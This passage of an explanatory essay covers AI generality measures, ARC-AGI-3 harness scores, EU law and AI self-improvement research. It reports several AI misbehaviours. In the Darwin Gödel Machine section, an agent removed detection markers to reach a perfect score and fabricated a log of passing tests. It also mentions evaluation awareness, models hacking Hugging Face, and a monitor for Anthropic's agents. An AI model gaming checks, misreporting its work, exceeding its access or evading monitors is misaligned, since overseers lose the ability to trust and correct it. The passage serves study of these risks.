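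A low rank on this scale does not mean a system is safe. A missile detector that could start a war by mistake would rank near the bottom with Deep Blue, well below the harmless table-keeper.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. That would require solving the halting problem, which means predicting for every program whether it will ever stop, and this is provably impossible. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests favouring environments that a computer can run quickly instead of those with short descriptions. Either way, a real test can only sample a finite number of environments.

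The formula includes every task, but how much each one counts depends on somebody's choice of programming language. The language affects the length of an environment's description, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter expect the difference between reasonable languages to be small, but a difference of ten bits changes the weight by a factor of about a thousand.

### Ten abilities and one average

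*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes the opposite approach and uses a short list of ten abilities, drawn from an established psychological theory of human intelligence. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Each ability is worth up to 10 points, for a total of 100. GPT-4 scored 27, and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, scored a little under 60. Both scored close to zero for storing new long-term memories.

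Goldfeder and colleagues object that a list of human abilities cannot measure generality because it leaves out everything people can't do. A more practical difficulty is combining the scores into a total. In this invented example, two systems have opposite strengths, and each figure is the percentage of available points for that ability.

| Ability | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 90 | 10 |
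| Reading and writing | 90 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 90 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 90 | 10 |
| Retrieving memories | 90 | 10 |
| Working memory | 10 | 90 |
| Storing new memories | 10 | 90 |
| Vision | 10 | 90 |
| Hearing | 10 | 90 |
| Speed | 10 | 90 |
| **Average** | **50** | **50** |

System A could draft a contract or explain how a poison works, but it would forget the conversation and could not steer anything. System B could follow someone through a crowd and remember the route the next day, but it could hardly read a sign on the way. A regulator worried about chemical weapons would examine A closely, and one worried about surveillance would examine B, but the average of 50 gives neither regulator a reason to do so.

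The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, penalises uneven scores. System A gets √(90 × 10) = 30, while a system that scores 50 at everything gets 50. But System B also gets 30, because it has the same ten scores in a different order. Any formula that treats the abilities alike will give A and B the same result, so a user needs to see the whole profile. Hendrycks and colleagues publish the profile alongside the total, and they warn that a high total could hide a crippling gap, such as an inability to remember anything new.

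### Learning a game without instructions

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that lists of skills measure the wrong thing, because a developer can produce almost any skill with enough training. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it already knew, how much practice it had, and how far the new task is from the old ones. A driving program that has practised on a million streets shows little intelligence by driving down one more, much less than a program would show by working out an unfamiliar game in 20 moves.

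Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests based on this idea. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest test, which has the same name and consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but is not told the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each has several levels that build on what the player learned earlier.

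The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, then for an AI that is no faster than the baseline

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a system that plays the first three perfectly and then gets stuck earns 6/15, or 40 percent. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the AI can think for any length of time between them without lowering its score.

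The foundation states that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, but it required only two people to complete every level of a game before keeping it. According to *VISTA* (2026), a paper on another AI system for such games, ten first-time players tried each game, and 486 members of the public took part in the testing. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper adds that six or more people solved many of the games. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished it, so players who gave up do not affect it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but one would expect an average well below 100 percent under these rules.

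When the test came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on the same day, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They differ in the harness used, which is the software that shows the model each screen, records the game and passes on the model's moves. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses the history when a game gets long, using features that OpenAI built for its own models.

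The two headline scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results allow a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the same weights, changing the harness added about 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and more than 60 with reasoning effort set to none.

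OpenAI had explained the likely reason in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The official harness then in use deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

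Some harnesses supply strategy as well as preserving memory. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on games the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent unaided and 97.1 percent with one of these harnesses. In another game, it scored 0 percent with and without the harness. The handmade strategy helped where it fit the game, and much of the credit for the 97.1 percent belongs to the people who wrote it. By contrast, the memory features in Astra's adapter contain no strategy for these games.

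Neither critics nor supporters have always kept this distinction. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, independent researchers warn that Astra's records depend on heavy optimisation of prompts, the instructions given to a model, but ARC Prize's account of the adapter describes retained reasoning and compressed history instead. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW in its own earlier coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the standard harness.

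Both of Astra's scores are valid, but they are useful for different purposes. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it treats them all the same way, while the adapter is closer to what a customer receives. The higher score matters most for judging whether a model is limited enough to be safe, because anyone who can change the software around the model may be able to reach that score. A developer who tested Astra only in the standard harness and certified that it could not learn most unfamiliar games would have been proved wrong the same afternoon.

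Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels with the adapter and maximum effort, which is impressive by the foundation's own measure of efficiency. But that measure leaves out money and energy. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that set, while the testers received around $13 per game attempted, plus a bonus for completing one. In a separate trial that let it run code, Astra, a general system, wrote narrow programs as it needed them, including one for finding its way through a maze and another for predicting where the guards would walk.

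Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. ARC Prize regards the result as meaningful progress but does not claim that it marks the arrival of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither. OpenAI later launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

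A high score can also come from preparation. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site, reports that a team called Tufa Labs won the foundation's separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent. Teams may build their entries for this one contest, so a program that can only play such games could do well on a test of general intelligence. The foundation keeps purpose-built systems off its official table of results for that reason. Legg and Hutter illustrated the general problem in 2007 with random sequences. If people defined a random sequence as one that passed a fixed set of checks, somebody could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all.

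### What a failed test leaves open

When a system succeeds at a task, it shows that it can do that task, at least under those conditions. The main exception is a test whose answers it has already seen in some form. The foundation suspects this happened with its two earlier tests, in which the player completes patterns on coloured grids. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's own code for the colours, although nobody had given it the code or named the test. It had evidently seen a great deal of ARC material in training, so its correct answers showed skill at puzzles of that type but were weaker evidence that it could cope with something new.

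Failure is harder to interpret. OpenAI tripled Sol's first score by changing two settings, though that score had seemed to show that Sol could not learn these games. The rules of a test can also produce a zero. To save money, the foundation stops an AI that has used five times the usual human number of actions on a level, so a system that would have succeeded with six times the human number gets the same score as one that would never have succeeded.

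Chance adds to the uncertainty. Suppose a tester asks a model 100 times to do something dangerous and it fails every time. If its true success rate were 3 percent, the probability of 100 failures in a row would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the tester can't confidently rule out a rate that high. At that rate, 100,000 later requests would produce 3,000 successes. This estimate assumes that the tester's requests were as skilful as the later ones.

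A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. This makes a poor result on a dangerous task less reassuring, though it does not prove that the model hid any ability.

No request will make a face matcher write a computer virus, because it has no way to output one, and Watson's software could not have steered a car. Engineers can establish these limits from the systems' inputs and outputs, without relying on failed tests. A language model outputs text, which can be a poem, a recipe or a working program, so the form of its output rules out very little and people have to rely on testing. The most useful distinction between the two kinds of system may be whether engineers can establish a system's limits from its design or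 can only search for them by testing. This distinction doesn't depend on how intelligent either system is.

### The line in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies a model as general-purpose if it displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its developer sells it. The Act does not specify how much generality is significant or how many tasks make a wide range.

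The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer a rule of thumb that treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. By Aguirre's figures, GPT-4's training took about 200 times that many operations, and AlphaFold's took 1/500 as many. The Act sets a separate threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties.

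The Commission does not treat size as generality. One of its examples is a model that only transcribes speech. Although this model generates text, it is not general-purpose, even if its training compute passed the threshold, because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. In its guidelines, the Commission reaches the same conclusion about large models built for playing chess or video games, or for simulating the weather. A model below the threshold can also count as general-purpose if it is broad enough. Computing power is only an easy first check, and in doubtful cases someone still has to judge what the model can do.

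Mökander and colleagues call a yes-or-no classification a "switch", one that ranks systems by risk a "ladder", and one that rates them on several dimensions a "matrix". They think a good classification should suit its purpose, be simple and clear, and stay stable. The Commission's threshold is simple but less likely to be stable, because more efficient training would erode it, as it would Aguirre's cap.

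Many companies build products on general-purpose models, and the EU AI Act requires the original developer to give them information they could not easily obtain for themselves. Breadth is a sensible trigger for that duty, but it would be a poor way to decide which systems can hurt people, and the Act does not use it for that. Face matchers are not general-purpose, yet the Act lists remote biometric identification, which includes picking faces out of a crowd, among its high-risk uses. It also largely bars police from using such identification live in public places.

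### Three questions of fact

Even if no single line separates narrow AI from general AI, we can still ask questions about particular systems, and the answers matter more to safety than whether a system is called narrow or general. The four views disagree on three questions of fact.

Armitage treats a system's ability to change itself as a mark of AGI, while Omohundro expects any sufficiently powerful machine with a goal to find a way to do so. For those who think narrow and general AI differ only in degree, calling a system narrow doesn't establish whether it can change itself, so each system has to be examined.

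Aguirre's safe harbour and Drexler's services both assume that training for a narrow task produces a roughly narrow system. But fine-tuning a general model on a small set of examples can change its behaviour far outside those examples.

People can use a system beyond its limits even if it gains no new abilities. A robotaxi can meet conditions its designers didn't plan for, and police can treat a facial recognition system's list of possible matches as an identification. Bundy worries about people who trust a machine beyond its competence, and Branwen worries about people who give it more control because they gain from doing so.

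## Whether a narrow system can change itself, and whether that is what makes it safe

Software that changes itself is much older than the argument about narrow AI. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on language-model agents, cites just-in-time compilation, in which a running program translates parts of itself into faster machine code but still gives the same answers. To judge whether self-modification matters for safety, we therefore need to know which part of a system changes and who controls the change.

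### Four things that can change

A system may keep adjusting its weights after a customer installs it. Some spam filters similarly update their word scores each time a user marks a message as junk. Driving systems, face matchers and Watson normally don't change themselves this way. According to Sakana AI's blog post *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, most current AI systems learn only during training and then stay fixed.

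A system may also store new information and use it later without changing its weights. A face matcher does this when someone adds a face to its database, and Watson had to keep track of the score during a match. Some phones update their stored record of the owner's face after successful unlocks, to account for ageing or a new beard. A narrow system is then modifying itself, and the change can make it worse at its task. If a phone also learned from the face of anyone who typed the right passcode, the owner's brother could use the code to gradually train it to accept his face.

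The third possibility is that a system edits its own code and tools. Autonomous cars, facial recognition and Watson normally can't do this, because no computer runs their output as a program, but a language-model agent with the right permissions can.

Finally, a system may help train its successor. A robotaxi does this in a weak sense when its recordings become training data for the next version, but engineers decide what to train and whether to release it. An agent that writes the training code and analyses the results has a much larger role.

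### Locked and adaptive medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to write rules about such changes, because a program that reads medical scans could in principle keep learning in the hospital. The FDA calls software "locked" if the same input always produces the same output, whereas adaptive software can change its behaviour as it learns. Locked software is easier to approve because the version in the hospital remains the one the agency reviewed.

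However, a locked program may misread images from a hospital's new scanner until the manufacturer releases an update, and a significant update normally needs a new review. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve certain changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the intended changes, explains how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

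Suppose a company sells a program that detects one eye disease in photographs. Its plan might let it retrain the program on pictures from a new camera, as long as the new version still finds at least 90 percent of the known cases in a fixed test set. The company could not use the plan to add a second disease, because the changes must stay within the product's intended use.

Such a plan can cover changes the software makes automatically as well as those engineers make by hand. The FDA therefore does not treat the ability to change as unsafe in itself. The manufacturer has to set limits beforehand, so the system stays bounded even though it is no longer locked.

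### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go

A narrow system can improve greatly without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) began with random play and the rules of Go, and learned only from games against itself, whereas the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had studied human games.

Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability *p* for each possible move and an estimate *v* of who will win. The training repeats four steps:

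1. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 possible continuations, guided by the network. This search gives a new probability π for each move, which is usually a better guide than the network's first guess.
2. The program finishes the game against itself and records the result *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
3. The training software adjusts the weights to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*, plus a small penalty for large weights. The first part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting winners, and the second as its first guess gets closer to the result of the search.
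4. The new network takes over the self-play only if it wins more than 55 percent of 400 games against the old one. Two equally strong networks would produce such a result only about 2 percent of the time.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none.

DeepMind's researchers supplied AlphaGo Zero's whole training loop, including the search, the error formula, the network's structure, and the decision about when to stop. The system changed its weights by playing, but it could not edit any of that software. Its success is evidence against the claim that a narrow system cannot improve itself, but not against the claim that such a system stays within its task.

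### A program that rewrote its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) rewrote its own code while its weights stayed fixed. It is named after the "Gödel machine" proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine used tests instead.

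They began with one coding agent, made up of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. They then ran 80 rounds of the following process:

1. The program picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours agents with high scores and few descendants, but every agent has some chance.
2. The chosen agent analyses the records of its own tests, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it.
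3. The program tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, then on more if it does well.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the program discards it.

The archive matters because a change that lowers the score may lead to a better version later. Twice in one run, an ancestor of the eventual best agent scored worse than its parent.

The best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. A human programmer might have suggested many of the new features. The first agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it, but later ones could replace a single passage. Some made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best.

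The program selected agents by their scores on one test, but their gains carried over to another, which suggests that they had not only adapted to the quirks of the first. When Zhang and colleagues tried the best SWE-bench agent on Polyglot, it scored 28.9 percent, about twice the first agent's score. The best Polyglot agent gained less on SWE-bench, where the score rose from 20 to 24.5 percent. The new code also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent solved 19 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5 percent.

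In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements in its descendants never affected how it made later ones. Progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the agents in the main run had become better at improving themselves as well as at the tests. But people still controlled much of the process. The agents could not edit the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the model's weights. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

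### A perfect score for the wrong reason

Some agents only appeared to succeed. When its record of earlier work grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up a tool's output instead of running the tool. In one case it wrote a log showing that software tests had passed, although none had run. The false log became part of the agent's working record, and Sakana AI reports that the agent later treated its code as tested.

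Zhang and colleagues ran the machine again to see whether it could fix this fault. They had the software add markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. The maximum score was 2, and the researchers hid the scoring code from the agents. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by making real improvements. Another reached 2 after only two changes because it removed the markers, which it had been told to leave alone. The fault was still there, but the check could no longer detect it.

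The researchers caught this because the archive recorded every change. They also ran all the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and reported no evidence of malicious behaviour. Still, the example shows a weakness in any plan that approves changes in advance. Such a plan is only as reliable as its test, and this agent could edit something the test relied on. The company with the eye-disease program can avoid this particular problem by keeping its test set and scoring software where the retrained program cannot access them.

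### Why programming is a special case

The Darwin Gödel Machine could build on its own improvements because editing an agent is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at editing itself. Most narrow skills don't work this way. A face matcher that becomes more accurate does not get better at designing face matchers. A stronger Go network gave AlphaGo Zero better games to learn from, but the network could not write a better training loop.

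*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the method beyond programming. It puts the agent that performs a task and the agent that makes the changes into one editable program, so the procedure for making improvements can itself be improved. Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its tools while it works, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Agentic Large Language Models* emphasises that the fewer limits people put on such processes, the harder it is to ensure that the changes keep helping.

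The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a general-purpose language model to edit its code. Someone could use a similar agent to improve a face matcher, and the product might still only compare faces. But the combined system would no longer be narrow, because it would include a model that can write many kinds of software. An inspector would need to know whether that model stays with the developer or ships with the product.

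### When an agent would choose to change itself

A system may be able to change itself without having any reason to do so. Omohundro expected a goal-seeking machine to protect its goal from change, but *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future. In the paper's model, which resembles one that Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring published in 2011, one part of each action affects the world and the other selects the program or goal that will govern the next action.

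Their example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a computer. Its goal is to earn rewards for winning. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces this goal with one that gives a score of 1 whatever happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent would win 60 of its next 100 games if it kept its goal, but only 5 if it changed the goal, because it would stop trying. Ignoring any preference for earlier wins, three kinds of agent would value the options as follows.

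| Type of agent | How it values a plan | Keep the goal | Change the goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have later | 60 | 100 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that it will go on playing as before | 60 | 60 | Has no preference, and may change by accident |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for how the change will affect its play | 60 | 5 | Keeps its goal |

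Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent which starts with the best policy for its goal will make only harmless changes to itself. It might speed up its calculations, for instance, but any new program would still choose the best actions for the original goal. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that a certain kind of agent would not modify itself. The later theorem is stronger because it covers every optimal realistic agent, including one that chooses at random between equally good options.

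The theorem doesn't make a realistic agent safe. If its designers gave it the wrong goal, it would resist their attempts to correct the mistake. It might also tamper with the chess program to report false wins, since this would change the agent's information but not its goal. And the proof assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself would do.

An ordinary chess program never faces this choice, because it can only output legal moves. The agent in the example can change itself because it can type anything and the computer has a bug. Everitt and colleagues define self-modification so broadly that it includes a Mars rover damaging its own computer by driving into a rock. A robotaxi could modify itself in that sense. But they do not count learning by a fixed rule, so AlphaGo Zero's training would probably not qualify. Two people who agree on all the facts about a system could therefore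 still disagree about whether it can modify itself.

### Whether capable systems would avoid self-improvement

Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that even an AI capable of improving itself might have good reason not to. He accepts the standard case that a highly capable AI with the wrong goals would threaten people, and points out that such a system would threaten a less capable AI for the same reasons. He says words such as "fear" and "want" can be read as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would act.

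In one of his examples, developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal. The AI then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor finds casting more efficient and learns to value that instead. It makes more clips, which the developers count as an improvement, but the original AI now has a powerful rival for the world's metal. The original cannot simply copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of weights in a form nobody can yet interpret.

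Making identical copies might not solve the problem either. If the AI's goal is to maximise its own output of bent metal, each copy would have the same goal for its own output and would compete with the original. Faster hardware is less risky, but Salib thinks a much faster version might still develop different priorities.

An AI's behaviour would depend on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a more capable successor, and making that successor share its goals. Salib considers all six possible orders, and thinks recognising the danger is easiest and making the successor share its goals is hardest. In that order, an AI would see the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait until it could make the successor share its goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off when AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if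 the decision is left to the AI systems.

An AI could also develop its abilities in an order that would lead it to improve itself without pausing, but only if it learned unusually early how to control a successor's goals. Salib replies that if this were so easy, people would probably manage it too, and could make AI safe before it improved itself.

His order had some support in 2024, when GPT-4 could explain the arguments about AI risk but was not very good at machine-learning research. But a system that can explain an argument may not act on it. Salib's reasoning depends on the system having its own goals and protecting them. A model that simply carries out the research tasks it receives would help build its successor whenever a company asked. The argument is also weaker for changes like those in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which left the model and whatever goals it had learned unchanged.

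Salib expects self-improvement to come from general systems, but he adds in a footnote that people might build narrow systems with no awareness of their own goals and use them to improve other AI. He calls this a serious danger, although such a system would not be self-improving in his sense.

### Fixed weights in general systems

Fixed weights do not make a system safe, since most general-purpose systems have them too. Kriuk points out that even the largest models have a rigid structure. A language model does not turn into a decision tree, which is a simple sequence of yes-or-no questions, when a problem suits one. Yet in 2026 some general-purpose systems acted outside their authorised scope. OpenAI models, for example, hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

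Breaking into a computer takes skill and some form of access, but an AI system doesn't need to change its own weights to do it. A just-in-time compiler, by contrast, changes itself constantly without being a threat to anyone.

Fixed weights are still useful because, as with locked medical software, the test results continue to apply to the system in use. If the weights change every night, someone has to keep testing the system. But locking a system doesn't reveal a fault that the tests missed.

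### AI at work on its successors

A system's weights stay fixed only until the next version, and AI systems now do a growing share of the work on new versions. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports, from Anthropic's figures, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is one step below full autonomy and means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated, doing large parts under close direction, in more than 90 percent of the work. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

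These are Anthropic's figures about its own product. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work carries its own risk. The trend is probably more informative than the exact percentage, if Anthropic rated the work the same way each time.

Supervision is also partly automated. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time, and a monitor checked each action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in a month with more than a billion decisions. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and passed about 50 of them to people. We can't tell from the low blocking rate alone whether the agents rarely attempted anything wrong or the monitor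 missed some of what they did.

### Whether the improvements feed on themselves

AI can speed up AI research without setting off a runaway process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong the feedback would have to be to cause one. It starts with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach the same level of ability. By one simple measure, the computing power needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

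Their basic condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

*s* + *r* × *c* > 1

Here *c* is the percentage rise in AI capability when efficiency rises by 1 percent, and *r* is the percentage rise in the pace of further improvements when capability rises by 1 percent. Their product measures the feedback through AI. The number *s* measures the direct effect of past progress, which may make new ideas easier or harder to find. The condition assumes a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of computing power.

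Suppose *s* is 0.4, *r* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5. The total is then 0.8, so the growth rate falls as efficiency rises, unless people add researchers or computers. If AI became more useful in research and *r* rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate even without more researchers or computers.

Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate from real data. They measure capability on an index from Epoch AI and calculate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for the feedback to sustain itself. Since the launch of coding agents, the actual figure has been around 9 percent. The feedback appears to be getting stronger, though, and acceleration in the near future is still possible under their model. The researchers stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

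Other parts of the work may also slow progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's engineers now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. Some gains have a natural ceiling, and under Amdahl's law, the parts of the work that aren't sped up limit the overall gain. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts" that may end when the easier improvements run out.

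In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the feedback loop requires only the ability to improve AI algorithms. A system could become much better at that without getting better at medicine, management or most other work, a possibility that the usual argument about narrow AI overlooks. Cunningham and colleagues call this a simplification, and they think progress might also extend to mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check. But if they are right about the loop, a fairly narrow skill could be enough to drive it. A program that only optimised AI training might qualify for Aguirre's safe harbour for narrow systems, whereas Miotti and colleagues would bar it from any major role in building better AI.

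## Whether training for a narrow task yields a narrow system

Aguirre's safe harbour for narrow systems assumes that people can control what a system can do by choosing what to train it for. Developers have two main ways to build a system for a narrow task. They can train a new network on examples of that task, as face-matching companies have usually done, or fine-tune a general-purpose model, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples.

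*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) found that neither way is as simple as it sounds. The three MIT researchers would like narrow systems to succeed, because they may be cheaper to run, easier to understand and less likely to have dangerous abilities. But they point out that the best AI systems in any field are now general ones. The models that are best at mathematics can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking, and most specialised models begin as general ones.

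### Easier tasks first

Michaud and colleagues invented a puzzle made of ones and zeros to find out when a network can learn a narrow task by itself. Each example begins with a few control bits, which indicate which of the remaining bits to check. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those bits are ones, and 0 otherwise.

In a small version of the puzzle, task A might use positions 1, 4 and 6, and task B positions 2, 3 and 5. In the string 1 0 1 1 0 0, task A's positions hold two ones, so its answer is 0. Task B's positions hold a single one, so its answer is 1. When both control bits are on, the network has to count all six positions, which hold three ones, so the answer is 1. A network that can already do A and B only needs to combine their two answers.

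In the main experiment, the network had to learn which of 64 bits mattered for each task. Each of four simple tasks used four bits, and the composite task used all 16 of those bits. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 bits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Someone who counted only 15 of the 16 correct bits would predict the answer no better than by tossing a coin.

When the training examples included the simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite one, usually within 200 million examples. None of 40 networks trained on the composite task alone had learned it after 2 billion. Only a fifth of the examples in the successful mixture were composite, so a shortage of relevant examples does not explain the failures. Networks with one hidden layer instead of two learned more slowly, and 19 of them succeeded. This fits the idea that the first layer solves the simple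 tasks and the second combines the results.

If useful real-world skills are built this way, a developer may have to train a broad system to get a good narrow one. But Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and say it is not clear how strong the effect is for real tasks. In many fields, people do train specialist systems only on their own subject. The researchers give the example of self-driving cars, which don't need the huge collection of text that a language model learns from. AlphaGo Zero also became superhuman at Go by training only on Go.

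### Cutting a skill out of a network

A developer who needs broad training could still try to narrow the network afterwards. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, because the developer could delete those for the unwanted skills. Michaud and colleagues tried to narrow networks that had learned two separate families of their puzzle, aiming to keep one composite task and remove the other.

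The researchers removed each neuron in turn and measured how much the error on the wanted task changed. They then pruned the network, deleting the least important neurons first. The wanted and unwanted skills were often entangled. Even after the researchers had pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little more training often brought back part of the unwanted one. How entangled the skills were depended on the random numbers from which training had started, so two networks with the same design and the same training examples could give different results.

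Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping its skills separate. A popular explanation for why they overlap, called superposition, is that a network needs to represent more things than it has neurons, so each neuron has to help represent several.

The researchers then changed what the network was rewarded for. They trained it further on the wanted task alone, while minimising

error + λ × (|*θ*₁| + |*θ*₂| + … + |*θ*ₙ|)

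Here |*θ*ᵢ| is the overall size of the weights attached to neuron *i*, and λ sets how much size matters. A neuron with two weights of 3 and 4 has a size of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so it adds 5λ to the total. If the neuron reduces the error by less than that, training tends to shrink its weights towards zero. Because the penalty applies to whole neurons, it tends to concentrate the wanted skill in a few of them and shrink the others. After this treatment, the team could prune the network much further and could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

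They also compared ways of making small specialists on more natural tasks, including recognising only the even digits in a standard collection of handwritten numbers. Pruning a large network trained on all ten digits worked better than training a small one from scratch or using distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to copy the outputs of a large "teacher". Of these methods, only aggressive pruning could reliably reach 97 percent accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

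The second task was to predict the next piece of text in Python code. The team pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, then trained it further on Python. For a given size and amount of data, this again beat distillation and training from scratch, though the researchers call the result tentative. After enough further training, a model that had lost random parts did about as well as one that had lost the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. This suggests that the model has no separate set of "Python neurons".

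For the digit and Python models, Michaud and colleagues measured only the skill they wanted to keep. They did not test whether the pruned language model could still write about medicine or history, which they list as a limitation. Their experiments therefore show how to make a model smaller while keeping it good at one task, but not that the 
smaller model has lost its other abilities.

Whether strong specialists are possible may depend on what general ability consists of. If a large model's range comes from a collection of separate skills, engineers should in principle be able to copy out the ones they need. But if the model applies one method to everything, a specialist as good as the general model might need the whole method. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

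### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Fine-tuning starts from the whole general model and removes nothing. Training on a single task can also change the model's behavior far beyond that task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) show this in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a *Nature* article that extends an experiment they first reported in February 2025.

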